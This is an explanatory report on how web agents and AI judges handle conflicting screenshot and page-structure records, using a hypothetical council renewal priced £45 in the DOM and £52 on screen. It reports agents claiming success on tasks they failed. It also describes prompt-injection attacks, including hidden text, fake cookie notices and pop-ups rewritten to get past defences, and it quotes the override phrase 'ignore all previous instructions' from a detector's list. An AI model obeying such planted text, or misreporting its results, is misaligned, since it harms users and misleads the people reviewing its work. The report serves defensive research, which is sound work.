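
A reviewer can tell from a log that the garden-waste agent received both a screenshot with £52 and a DOM extract with £45, but not which price the agent acted on. Experiments on other models give some idea of which is more likely. The most direct are by Zhang and colleagues, whose crawler found the 225 mismatches on live sites. In their tests, models often repeated the value in the page's structure even when they could read a different value on the screen.

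### Changing one record at a time

The study uses 735 test items, called probes. Each has a real screenshot, a text copy of the interface's structure, and a multiple-choice question about one element, such as what text appears on a highlighted control. The correct answer always matches the screenshot.

| Probes | Number | How the two records differ |
|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | 120 | The researchers replaced the element's text in the structure |
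| Live web pages | 225 | The mismatch was already there |
| Icons, images and switches on phones | 50 | The structure describes the element as text |
| Desktop icons and labels | 60 | The structure gives the wrong type |
| Android elements that may be absent | 250 | The structure lists an element that the screen may not show |
| Visible Android controls | 30 | No conflict, as a check on perception |

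In one web probe, researchers changed a control's label from "Reservations" to "Budget Truck" in the DOM but left the screenshot unchanged. They then asked the same question with matching records, with the edited DOM and the original screenshot, with only the screenshot, with only the DOM, and with neither. Only the DOM differs between the first two conditions, so if a model answers "Reservations" in the first and "Budget Truck" in the second, the edit caused the change.

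To check whether the invented replacements were more misleading than anything on a real site, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the 225 natural mismatches on five measures of how much two strings differ. On each measure, at least 93% of the edited pairs fell within the range that covers the middle 90% of the natural ones.

### The Perception-Fusion Gap

A model can get a conflict wrong by misreading the screen, or by reading the screen correctly and still going with the structure. The study's main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG), isolates the second kind of error:

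PFG = probes read correctly from the screenshot alone but answered from the structure in a conflict ÷ probes read correctly from the screenshot alone

Suppose a model gets ten council pages, each with one price on the screen and a different one in the DOM. From the screenshots alone, it reads eight prices correctly. When it also gets the DOM, it answers with the DOM's price on seven pages, five that it had read correctly and two that it had misread. It followed the DOM in 7 ÷ 10 = 70% of cases, and its PFG is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625.

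The first three columns of results below come from the 120 edited web probes. The last column comes from 42 stale snapshots on live sites. The researchers didn't test OpenAI's models on those snapshots.

| Model | Correct from screenshot alone | Followed the structure in a conflict | PFG | Followed a stale snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 0.51 | – |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 0.69 | – |
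| GPT-5.4 nano | 90% | 61% | 0.57 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 41% | 0.30 | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 85% | 77% | 0.71 | 76% |
| InternVL3-8B | 89% | 79% | 0.75 | 88% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 92% | 51% | 0.45 | 45% |

A model might pass the screenshot-only test by guessing from the rest of the page, so the researchers repeated the test on the four open-weight models (the last four in the table), showing them only a tight crop of the element. The gaps stayed about the same.

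Two people answered 120 of the probes using the same screenshots and structure. They chose the on-screen value 94% to 95% of the time and the conflicting value 3% of the time. The comparison with the models somewhat favors people, because they were told to pick the value on the screen and could answer "cannot tell", while the models got a neutral prompt. Their answers still show that the screenshots were legible enough to settle nearly all the questions.

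Following the structure is sometimes right. In another 180 probes, the researchers blurred the element until two models did little better than guessing, at 54% and 59%. Adding a correct structure raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%. When the structure was wrong, they repeated its value in 84% and 92% of cases. If the garden-waste agent had received a screenshot too small to read, it would probably have taken £45 from the DOM.

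### Stale values and differing labels

Only 182 of the 225 live-site probes counted, because two annotators had to be able to read the on-screen value. In 140 of these, the visible text differed from an `aria-label`, which gives screen readers an element's name, or from a `title`, which browsers show when the pointer rests on the element. The open models followed these labels at most 8% of the time. In the other 42, the snapshot was stale, and the models followed its old value 38% to 88% of the time.

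The labels mostly described an element in different words, while the stale snapshots gave an earlier value for the same thing. The council's £45 directly contradicts £52, so it is more like a stale snapshot even if it is in an `aria-label`. The 8% figure is therefore little reassurance when a label contains an outdated price.

Models also reported elements that weren't on the screen. Two people confirmed that 114 of the Android elements were absent. When given both the screenshot and the structure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported 99% of these elements as visible, InternVL3-8B 94%, OS-Atlas-7B 75% and Qwen3-VL-30B 19%. Misreading the screen partly explains Qwen2.5-VL-7B's figure, since it detected only 45% of the absences from the screenshot alone. The structure's effect is clearer for InternVL3-8B, which detected 77% from the screenshot alone but changed its answer on 93% of those once it had the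 structure.

Qwen3-VL-30B, the largest of the open models, did well on absent elements but followed stale web values 76% of the time. A model can therefore handle one kind of conflict well and another badly. With icons and switches on phones, five of the seven models followed the screen in at least 80% of cases, so the problem is worst with text, including prices.

### Removing the conflicting value

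A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. To find out what drove the answers, Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. They set the embeddings of the conflicting value to zero and left the rest of the structure intact. In the garden-waste case, this would blank out "£45" but keep "Annual price".

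Qwen2.5-VL-7B then switched to the on-screen answer in 63% of the web cases where it had followed the structure. Blanking the same number of random tokens caused a switch in 3%. The figures were 56% and 5% for OS-Atlas-7B, and 30% and 8% for InternVL3-8B. The copied value was clearly a cause in all three models, but most of InternVL3-8B's answers didn't change, so something else must also influence that model.

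The researchers couldn't edit embeddings inside GPT-5.4, so they changed its prompt:

| Change to the input | GPT-5.4 followed the structure |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Shortened structure | 58% |
| Screenshot placed first | 24% |
| Conflicting value deleted, context kept | 14% |
| Cue that the screenshot is authoritative | 10% |
| Cue that the structure may be stale | 8% |

Moving the screenshot within the prompt more than halved the rate, so a reviewer needs the full prompt in its original order, not just a list of its contents.

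### From answers to clicks

The researchers next tested whether the same conflict changes what an agent does in MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, and AndroidWorld, an emulated phone. The agent had to click the element with a given label by choosing its number from a list. The researchers swapped the text of two entries but left the screenshot and positions unchanged.

Suppose the council's page shows a "Renew" button on the left and "Cancel" on the right. After the swap, the list would contain:

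```
[8] "Cancel"  centre (220, 400)
[9] "Renew"   centre (340, 400)
```

If the text list wrongly labels element 9 "Renew" when it is actually "Cancel", an agent that is told to click "Renew" and follows the text will press "Cancel". Three open models made this kind of mistake in 80% to 100% of probes. Including other wrong clicks, their error rate was 91% to 100%, compared with at most 5% when the list was correct.

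Part of this comes from how the agent has to name its target. To choose correctly, it must find "Renew" in the picture, ignore the list's text, and work out which entry matches that position. Two specialised agents, UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, give screen coordinates instead, so they can point directly at the word in the picture. They followed the swapped text in only 2% to 7% of probes.

These agents also had different training, so Zhang and colleagues ran one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with four ways of naming a target on the same phone screens:

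| How the model names its target | Followed swapped text | Errors with a correct list | Acted on an element that wasn't on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 11% | 43% | 84% |
| Element ID | 64% | 12% | 94% |
| List number | 90% | 4% | 95% |
| Text label | 98% | 2% | 100% |

Coordinates protected the model against swapped text but made it miss far more often on ordinary screens. They also gave little protection when the researchers added a list entry that matched nothing on the screen.

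These click tests don't apply directly to the garden-waste case, because the "Renew" button has the same text in both records and the conflicting price affects whether to click it, not where. The figures for answers are a better guide here. There is some evidence that a model's answers carry over into its actions. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 clicked the wrong element in 65% of the cases where its answer followed the structure and in 26% of those where it followed the screen.

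### One wrong step in a longer task

To test whether an agent can notice a mistake on the next screen and recover, the researchers ran three open models on 62 MiniWoB++ episodes of up to six clicks. The models succeeded in 77% to 86% of episodes with correct lists throughout, but in 21% to 29% when the researchers swapped the text at the first step only.

The models recovered from a wrong first click in 41% to 63% of cases when the task normally took one click, but failed in 97% to 100% of cases when it took two or more. The wrong click had changed the page, and accurate information at later steps didn't bring the models back to where they needed to be.

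Some of these tasks may have been impossible to complete after a mistake. Thirty of the 62 episodes required clicking buttons in a set order, where a wrong first click can't necessarily be undone. That limits what we can learn from the test about an agent's ability to correct itself, but it is realistic for purchases, since an agent that notices £52 on the confirmation page has already spent the money.

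### Three possible remedies

Zhang and colleagues compared an unprotected agent with three remedies:

- **A screenshot-first instruction.** The prompt tells the model to give priority to the pixels.
- **A certificate check.** The software crops the chosen element out of the screenshot and asks the model whether it shows the goal. If not, the software refuses the action.
- **A consistency gate.** The software makes the same check, but if it fails, it looks through the other elements on the screen for one whose pixels show the goal.

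These are the results for swapped text in MiniWoB++, across four open models:

| Remedy | Followed swapped text | Failed to take the right action | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 0 |
| Screenshot-first instruction | 92–97% | 95–100% | 0 |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 1 |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 1.8–2.0 |

Telling GPT-5.4 to trust the screenshot reduced its PFG from 0.51 to 0.05 when it only had to answer a question. The same instruction hardly changed what the open models clicked. The researchers' explanation is that an agent choosing from a list has to go back to the list to act, and the text there is still wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different models, but the explanation fits the results for coordinates and list numbers.

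The certificate check has a high failure rate because it refused 59% to 77% of conflicted actions, and each refusal counts as a failure. For a purchase, a refusal could be the best result, since the resident can look at the price and decide. But on AndroidWorld the check also refused many correct actions, and the failure rate without conflict rose to as much as 48%.

The consistency gate was the only remedy that reduced both kinds of error. It worked less well on AndroidWorld's crowded screens, where agents still followed the swapped text 55% to 77% of the time and needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra calls per action. It also relies on correct positions in the structure. *Probe to Act* (2026) describes an agent built on a similar idea. The agent matches DOM elements to pixels on demand before it acts and can recover targets missing from the DOM.

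As designed, neither the certificate check nor the gate would catch the garden-waste conflict. A crop of the "Renew" button would show "Renew", and the check would pass. To catch the conflict, a developer would have to crop the price too and ask whether it was £50 or less.

### Newer models and other kinds of conflict

The study's main results come from four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The three closed models were all from OpenAI, and the researchers accessed them in June 2026 through endpoints whose underlying model can change. The 42 stale probes came from only 11 sites, so the rates for them are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval extends down to 75% for InternVL3-8B's rate of 88%, and down to 25% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate of 38%. AI models did some of the labelling, though people labelled the absent Android elements.

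Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on later models. The closest work is *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The study paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer, then made either the chart or the report harder to read. Both of these models moved away from a degraded chart more strongly than from a degraded report. On arithmetic problems, where the image was a picture of text, GPT-5.6 Luna moved away more strongly from degraded text than from a degraded image. This suggests that newer models don't have a fixed preference for one source either. The study doesn't show how often models follow each source on clean web pages, because it measured how preferences shifted as a source became harder to read.

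Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation for why a model can follow text even if it gives images more weight. They tested four small open models with each source separately, then predicted the answers to conflicts with a simple sum:

score = prior + (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence)

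The prior is the model's preference when it is given neither the text nor the image. Evidence is positive if it supports the text's answer and negative if it supports the image's, so a positive score favours the text. The probability that the model gives the text's answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−score).

Suppose a model has no prior preference between £45 and £52. The DOM evidence is +6, which favours £45, and the screenshot evidence is −3, which favours £52. If the weights are 0.6 for text and 1 for images, the score is 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, and the probability of answering £45 is 65%. If resizing blurs the digits and weakens the image evidence to −1, the score rises to 2.6 and the probability to 93%.

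The sum accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. Text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as images, which makes sense because the passages stated the answer and the models had to interpret the pictures. The ratio was lower for images of documents, which most resemble a screenshot of a price. Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the document image when it was sharp, but a mild blur switched it to the text. The size of the image an agent receives can therefore affect which price it follows, even if the digits remain partly legible.

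How a model handles one kind of conflict may not predict how it handles another. InternVL3-8B followed the structure more than any other model in the web tests. But in *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), which pairs general images with conflicting text, InternVL3 followed the image more often. When the researchers reversed which answer each source supported, it still followed the image in 52.0% of pairs and the text in 15.2%.

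Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, gave agents screenshots, accessibility trees and HTML, separately and together. How often the agents completed tasks or followed planted instructions differed very little between these inputs. That would fit agents relying mainly on text, but the tests weren't designed to make the records conflict, so they can't show which one an agent followed.

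### AI judges of agent runs

Developers often have another AI model judge whether an agent completed its task. A judge given the garden-waste log could make the same mistake as the agent and accept £45.

Many judges would never see the price in the DOM because they are given only screenshots. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of judges for computer-using agents, gives them one screenshot per step and describes visual input alone as current practice. Shen and colleagues used only screenshots in their main experiments and treat accessibility trees as an aid to diagnosis.

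*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of record. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents as successes or failures. The researchers gave AI judges the agent's actions and reasoning, plus either the final accessibility tree or the final screenshot. Precision is the share of runs accepted by the judge that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepted.

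| Judge | Precision with tree | Precision with screenshot | Recall with tree | Recall with screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 69.4% | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 68.1% | 83.1% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 64.5% | 86.1% | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 64.5% | 89.8% | 86.1% |

All four judges accepted more of the successful runs when they had the tree. Precision changed little, rising for some judges and falling for others. GPT-4o mini was also tested with both records together, and its precision was 62.1%, lower than with the screenshot alone. With neither record, its precision was still 60.7%, so it must have based many of its verdicts on the agent's own account.

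In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which could inspect the finished state of office documents. Screenshots worked best for Word documents, while both records together worked best for spreadsheets. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as both records together.

None of these studies deliberately gave judges conflicting records, so they can't establish whether judges share the agents' tendency to follow the page structure over the screenshot. They do show that giving a judge both records doesn't reliably make it more accurate.

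There is better evidence that judges rely too much on what the agent wrote. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs labelled by people. By default, each judge received the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions. Selecting different screenshots changed average accuracy by less than half a percentage point and reversed 5% to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge did. Removing the agent's text reduced accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. The judges always had at least one screenshot in these comparisons, so the test doesn't show that they could do without images.

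The judges' most common error was accepting an incomplete task as complete. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge, was right on 89.7% of all runs but 69.7% of a harder set, which included many failed runs that ended with a claim of success. If the garden-waste agent finished by writing "Renewed at £45, within your limit", a judge might well accept that even if a screenshot showed £52.

Lù and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind. A user asked for the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened the second product in the first row. The agent wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. A judge without the screenshot had little chance of noticing the error, since the request depended on the page's layout.

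Removing all of the agent's text isn't a good solution, because the text includes the record of what the agent did. When Sun and colleagues removed only the reasoning and kept the actions, their judges' accuracy fell by 1.8 points, much less than when they removed both. A reviewer could use a verdict reached without the reasoning as a second opinion, and look more closely at any run where the two verdicts differ.

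The design of the judge may matter more than the model it uses. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that two earlier judges accepted at least 45% and 22% of failed runs, while a redesigned one accepted almost none. Putting the same newer model into the earlier judges helped only modestly. *VeriCUA* (2026) has the judge explore the application and lets it leave a run undecided. On one set of desktop tasks, it accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge that didn't explore, but it reached a verdict on only 78% of runs. That approach needs a working copy of the application. For the council's page, a judge could look up the amount charged for the subscription in the resident's account, if the council still listed it there.

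## Comparing the two records automatically

A program much simpler than an AI judge can compare the words in the DOM with those in the screenshot and ignore the agent's final message. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that does most of this. It searches PDFs and web pages for hidden instructions to AI models. For example, a job candidate might use white text in a CV to tell a recruiter's AI to recommend them.

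### How PhantomLint finds hidden text

Software that reads only the text of a document can't tell a hidden instruction from a visible one. It would flag any article about prompt injection, including Murray's own. PhantomLint therefore checks the rendered page as well. For a web page, it takes these steps:

1. It renders the page as an image and collects each piece of text in the DOM.
2. It compares each piece with a list of ten phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions". A small language model measures similarity in meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly. Text that resembles none of the phrases goes no further.
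3. It finds the bounding box of the suspicious text and crops that region out of the image.
4. It runs OCR on the crop.
5. It lists the words that are in the DOM text but not in the OCR result, and joins neighbouring words into passages.
6. It reports a passage only if the passage is both suspicious and missing from the image.

Murray calls the comparison in steps 3 to 5 the OCR consistency test. Unlike a visibility test, it doesn't need a separate rule for each CSS property, because the words are missing from the crop however the page hides them. The crop is empty for text pushed off the page, shows the banner for text under a banner, and is blank for white text on white. The OCR software can read text too faint for a person to see, such as #FEFEFE on white, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running it.

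The region read by OCR has to be small, because the words of a hidden line may also appear elsewhere on the page. Suppose the council's page hides the line "Garden waste £45" but displays "Garden waste £52" and "Bulky waste £45". OCR of the whole page would find every word of the hidden line, while OCR of that line's own box would find none.

Checking only suspicious text saves time and prevents false alarms, since an OCR mistake in an ordinary sentence never reaches the report. PhantomLint is still slow. On a 2021 laptop, it averaged 68 seconds per academic paper and 44 seconds per document in a mixed collection. At 44 seconds each, 10,000 pages would take about five days.

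PhantomLint as built wouldn't find the garden-waste conflict. "Annual price £45" doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so it wouldn't reach the OCR step. Even if it did, the program leaves out numbers when it looks for missing words. A developer could reuse the consistency test, but would have to select text that contains prices, dates or quantities, and compare the numbers too.

### What the false positive rate covers

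Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files with a hidden instruction | 26 (16 PDF, 10 HTML) | Found in all 26 |
| Papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference | 3,257 PDFs | 3 alarms, all false |
| Real documents with a hidden instruction | 113 | At least part of it found in all 113 |
| Real documents with a visible instruction | 6 | No alarms |

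The synthetic files covered nine ways of hiding text, including a malicious font that drew every character as a blank. Murray didn't test a font like the council's, which draws one digit as another. The consistency test should catch that kind of font too, as long as it compares numbers.

The perfect score on real documents probably overstates how well PhantomLint detects hidden instructions. Murray found many of the documents by searching the web for known phrases, and at least one of those phrases is also on PhantomLint's list. The collection therefore probably lacks hidden instructions in unusual wording, which would be the hardest for the program to detect.

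The false positive rate was about 0.092% (3/3,257). Two of the false alarms came from OCR errors on non-English letters, and the third from a block of very small type. Because the rate is based on only three false alarms, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.02% to 0.27%.

The rate is also per document and was measured after the phrase filter, on PDFs from one conference. Murray doesn't report how often the OCR result and the text disagreed before the filter, which a reviewer comparing prices would need to know. The collection has only two web pages without a hidden instruction, far too few to estimate a rate for the web.

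A harder test would include harmless files that closely resemble the malicious ones. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) describes a set of 29,322 PDFs that includes such look-alikes. One detector that used only the text got a perfect score, but it failed further checks for reliance on clues left by the way the researchers had made the files. Perfect detection on 26 synthetic files deserves similar caution.

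### Comparing in both directions

PhantomLint finds DOM text that is missing from the image. If the council's site draws £52 on a canvas and the DOM contains no price, there is no DOM text to look for. Thienpreecha and Subramanian describe the same problem in PDFs, where a detector that inspects only the embedded text may miss an attack that exists only in the pixels. The comparison therefore has to run both ways:

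missing from the image = DOM words − OCR words

missing from the DOM = OCR words − DOM words

If the DOM has "Annual price £45" and OCR reads "Annual price £52" in the same place, £45 appears only in the DOM and £52 only in the OCR text.

The second comparison starts from the screenshot. The software runs OCR on the whole image, notes the position of each word, and looks for DOM text whose box covers the same spot. For the five possible causes of the garden-waste conflict, the results would be:

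| Cause | Missing from the image | Missing from the DOM |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden old price | £45 | Nothing, if the visible £52 is ordinary text |
| Remapped font | £45 | £52 |
| Canvas with an outdated fallback | £45 | £52 |
| Canvas with no price in the DOM | Nothing | £52 |
| Reordered layout | Nothing | Nothing |
| Late price change | £45 | £52 |

A remapped font, an outdated fallback and a late price change all give the same pair of results. The boxes can help identify the fallback, because fallback text normally has no box. A remapped font and a late change both leave £45 in the DOM at the spot where the screen shows £52, so the reviewer needs the font file or a second copy of the DOM to tell them apart.

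Neither comparison detects reordered layout, because a crop around each price still contains that price. To find the swap in the council's grid, the software has to compare pairs instead of single words. It can pair each price in the DOM with the service name before it, and each price on the screen with the service name on the same line:

| Service | Price after it in the DOM | Price beside it on the screen |
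|---|---|---|
| Garden waste | £45 | £52 |
| Bulky waste | £52 | £45 |

Neither pair matches. The positions needed to pair the text on the screen can come from either the saved boxes or the OCR result.

Positions also help the software find the right text to compare. In six tasks chosen to test whether nearby DOM text helped Han's agent verify values, the agent looked up the text in five but corrected none of them. It searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements. A search for "price" on the council's page could also match too many elements, whereas few would have a box at the position where OCR found "£52".

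### False alarms over 10,000 steps

Many differences between the two sets of words are harmless:

- **OCR errors.** Small digits, pale text and decorative fonts are hard to read. The software should use the largest stored screenshot, even if the model received a smaller one.
- **Icons and pictures.** An icon font puts a character in the DOM that OCR can't match to a word. In the other direction, every word in a logo or photograph is missing from the DOM.
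- **Shortened text.** OCR can't find words that an ellipsis has replaced.
- **Content outside the viewport.** PhantomLint avoids this problem by rendering the whole document. Software that works from logged screenshots has to exclude boxes outside the viewport before it compares anything.
- **Closed menus and screen-reader text.** The program is right that this text isn't on the screen, but most of it has an ordinary purpose.

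When Zhang and colleagues compared visible text with labels and tooltips on live sites, they removed some harmless differences by ignoring any pair in which one string contained the other. "Renew" and "Renew garden-waste subscription" would count as a match under this rule. So would "£5" and "£52", which is why software should compare each number in full. The rule would also ignore a line cut off before "rising to £52 in April", although the missing words could matter to the resident.

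None of these studies measured false alarms on logged agent steps, but a rough estimate is possible. It assumes that each screenshot shows 100 pieces of text, that OCR misreads a word in 1% of them, and that 10.6% of the DOM's entries have no visible counterpart. The first two figures are guesses. The third is the rate Zhang and colleagues cite for a set of Android screens, and it may not hold for websites.

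| Check on 10,000 steps | Comparisons | Assumed false alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint as built | 10,000 pages | 0.092% | About 9 |
| Every piece of text | 1,000,000 | 1% + 10.6% | About 116,000 |
| Three key values on 200 important steps | 600 | 1% + 10.6% | About 70 |

At one minute per alarm, checking the second method's alarms would take over 1,900 hours, about a year of full-time work. Even at a tenth of the rate, it would produce 11,600 alarms. PhantomLint's nine alarms would be manageable, but it wouldn't check for wrong prices.

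The third method is the most practical. It checks only the steps that spend money, send something or are otherwise hard to undo, assumed here to be 2% of all steps, and compares only the values those actions depend on, such as the service, the price and the payment period. A reviewer could check 70 alarms in just over an hour. However, an agent can base its decision on a value from an earlier page, so the software also has to look for the key values in the preceding steps.

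### Cross-checks in the CaMeL agent

Comparing the records after the purchase can explain the mistake, but by then the resident has paid. Two research designs check different sources before the agent acts.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL, a design that protects agents from prompt injection by dividing the work between two models. A planner writes a complete program, with branches for expected situations, before the agent sees any page. A second model then reads the screen to supply details such as the coordinates of a button. Text on a page can't add actions to the program, because the planner never reads the page. But a misleading page can still cause the second model to give a wrong answer and send the program down the wrong branch.

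To catch such wrong answers, the researchers tested two checks:

- **DOM consistency.** A separate model receives the DOM, the proposed click and the instruction, and looks for a mismatch. For example, the click might land on an advert when the instruction was to close a cookie notice.
- **Multi-modal consensus.** Another model, typically from a different company, compares the screenshot with the instruction and the first model's answer.

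If a check fails, the agent stops and returns a record of its steps to the user. The researchers tried the checks on 17 harmless tasks and on adverts disguised as cookie notices:

| Set-up | Harmless tasks stopped | Attacks detected | Model cost for the 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without these checks | – | – | $5.40 |
| With DOM consistency | 4 of 17 | 6 of 10 | $11.57 |
| With multi-modal consensus | 3 of 17 | 5 of 10 | $18.37 |

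The figures for harmless tasks and costs cover up to five attempts at each task, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The detection figures come from different versions of the attack, so they can't be used to rank the checks. In nearly all the false alarms, a checker flagged a genuine cookie notice as fake. The researchers also found attacks that defeated each check.

On the council's page, both checks could pass, because the instruction would be to find the "Renew" button, and both the DOM and the screenshot would show one in the right place. The developer would also have to ask each model separately whether the service costs £50 or less.

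### Agents that need evidence for each action

*Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) makes such conditions explicit. In its design, the model can propose an action, but the model's description of the page doesn't count as evidence for that action.

The developer first lists the facts each type of action requires. A click, for example, requires that the named element exists at that position, fits the task and comes from a safe source. Separate programs then read the DOM, the accessibility tree and an OCR copy of the screen. When one finds a required fact, it issues a certificate, a small record with the value, position, source, time and level of trust. A final program, the gate, applies fixed rules to the certificates and then allows the action, prompts the user or blocks it.

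Suppose the council's developer adds a rule that "Renew" requires a price of £50 or less. The gate might receive these certificates:

| Source | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|
| DOM | £45 | 0 ms |
| Accessibility tree | £45 | 0 ms |
| OCR | £52 | 300 ms |

The gate blocks an action when evidence contradicts it, so the £52 should prevent the renewal even though two of the three sources give £45. The times would also show that the lower price came from an earlier capture. Without the added rule, the gate would check only the button and could allow the click.

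The researchers give an upper limit for the chance that the gate wrongly allows an action:

chance of error ≤ chance of a missing rule + chance of bypassing the gate + sum of the chances of a false certificate

Requiring the DOM program and the OCR program to agree reduces the number of facts that are wrongly certified. If the DOM program wrongly certifies a fact 5% of the time, the OCR program does so 2% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of cases.

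In 200 tasks the researchers generated, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 harmless ones. In a live browser, it stopped all 85 unsafe actions and allowed 30 of 35 harmless ones. It referred the other five to the user because it couldn't verify the site's address. With so few tests, the true share of unsafe actions the gate misses could still be as high as 2.7% for the generated tasks and 4.3% in the live browser.

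The most relevant result for the garden-waste case is for attacks in which the page shows a false fact, such as a wrong price, but gives the agent no instruction. These attacks succeeded 40% of the time when the gate used only one source and never when it used all three.

These results depend on protecting each source separately. In an early version, 15% of 1,500 attacks on the programs that issue certificates got past the gate. After four fixes, none of 1,700 did. When the researchers removed a fix that helps OCR detect look-alike letters, all 100 attacks using such letters succeeded. The researchers designed both the attacks and the fixes, so the result of zero covers known methods and may not hold for new ones.

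Missing rules are the other weakness. If a developer forgot the price condition, the gate would work as designed but still let the agent overspend. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to write the conditions for 12 new tools, and it produced 46% of those that experts considered necessary, or 88% under looser matching. Further testing and expert review filled the gaps.

### When both records are wrong

The DOM, the accessibility tree and the screenshot all come from the same page, so whoever controls the page can make them agree on something false. The council's site could put £45 in the HTML, display £45 on the screen and charge £52. Neither comparison would find a missing word, and all three certificates would support the renewal. The same thing would happen by mistake if the council had updated its payment system but not the page.

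An attacker may not need to control the whole page. The fake cookie notices in the tests by Foerster and colleagues were inside adverts, and some advert formats let the advertiser supply both the picture and the HTML.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang acknowledge that multiplying error rates doesn't work when one attacker controls several sources. When they attacked the accessibility tree and OCR together without the relevant fixes, all 100 attempts succeeded. Their design therefore establishes facts about trust using information from outside the page, such as the user's instruction, the browser's own record of the site's address and a list of approved sites. These can confirm that the agent is on the council's real site, but not that the site will charge the price it displays. The reviewer would need evidence such as a receipt or the resident's bank statement to confirm the charge.

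## Which record shows what the agent saw and what a user would have seen

A receipt for £52 would prove that the renewal exceeded the resident's £50 limit, but it wouldn't show whose mistake it was. The resident might still ask whether the agent received the right price, and whether a person looking at the same screen would have stopped.

One view is that the screenshot should be used to determine both what the agent saw and what a user would have seen, because people act on what a page displays. Another is that the DOM should be used for both, because it holds exact text, link addresses and the states of controls, and because many agents read it. A third view is that neither record shows what the agent saw, and only the input the agent received does.

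### The case for the pixels

People read, sign and pay according to what is on the screen. In Tritium's altered contract, a person who signs has read "Maryland", whatever the stored text contains. In another Tritium example, a human reviewer sees $2,000,000 while the text given to an AI model contains $1,000,000. A reviewer who agrees has presumably agreed to the larger sum, however the font file maps its digits. The same reasoning favours £52 on the council's page if a remapped font, a canvas or a rearranged layout caused the conflict.

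A screenshot also shows how prominent something is. If the council prints "rises to £52 in April" in tiny grey type, the accessibility tree lists those words in the same format as any other text. An agent that reads the tree might be better informed than a sighted resident. A reviewer who had only the tree would overestimate how likely the resident was to notice the increase.

But some facts that matter to a decision never appear on the screen.

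### Link destinations, ticked boxes and text outside the picture

A screenshot shows a link's label but normally not its destination. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents 360 test pages built around this gap. Each page has a picture of a real site, such as Walmart or the BBC, with a pop-up on top. One pop-up welcomes the visitor back and offers a "Continue" button for signing in. The button can start a file download, open a fake sign-in page, or open a page that asks for permissions.

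The researchers chose the pop-up's wording and the button's destination independently, so three of their pages can look the same even though clicking the button does something different on each. A reviewer can't tell from the screenshot which of the three pages the agent was on, but can find the address in the link's `href` attribute in the DOM.

The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the pop-ups to get past 21 defence set-ups, with up to ten rounds of feedback for each page. On average, about 92% of these attacks got the agent to complete the harmful action, such as typing into the fake sign-in page. Defences that inspected only screenshots couldn't check the pop-ups' hidden destination addresses, but that can't explain all of the attacks' success, because the model also tailored the wording to each defence.

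Even the DOM can be wrong about where a click leads, because a script can change the address at the moment of the click and a server can redirect the browser afterwards. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues scored their attacks using page addresses, the agent's actions and the sites' request logs, which are better evidence than the DOM of where the browser went.

The council's page might have two "Renew" buttons that look identical, one for garden waste and one for bulky waste. If their addresses end in `/renew/garden` and `/renew/bulky`, the DOM and the record of the click together show which service the agent tried to buy.

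The states of controls are similar. Suppose the form has a small box that authorises automatic renewal next year. In a shrunken screenshot the tick may be a smudge, while the accessibility tree has a plain entry:

```
- checkbox "Renew automatically" [checked]
```

As with drop-down menus, saved HTML is less reliable because it normally keeps the starting state. The accessibility tree can also be wrong. Some sites build their own checkboxes from ordinary elements and draw the tick with CSS, and a script may change the tick without updating the state that screen readers get. In that case, the screenshot is better evidence of what a sighted resident would have believed, and the submitted form data of what the council received.

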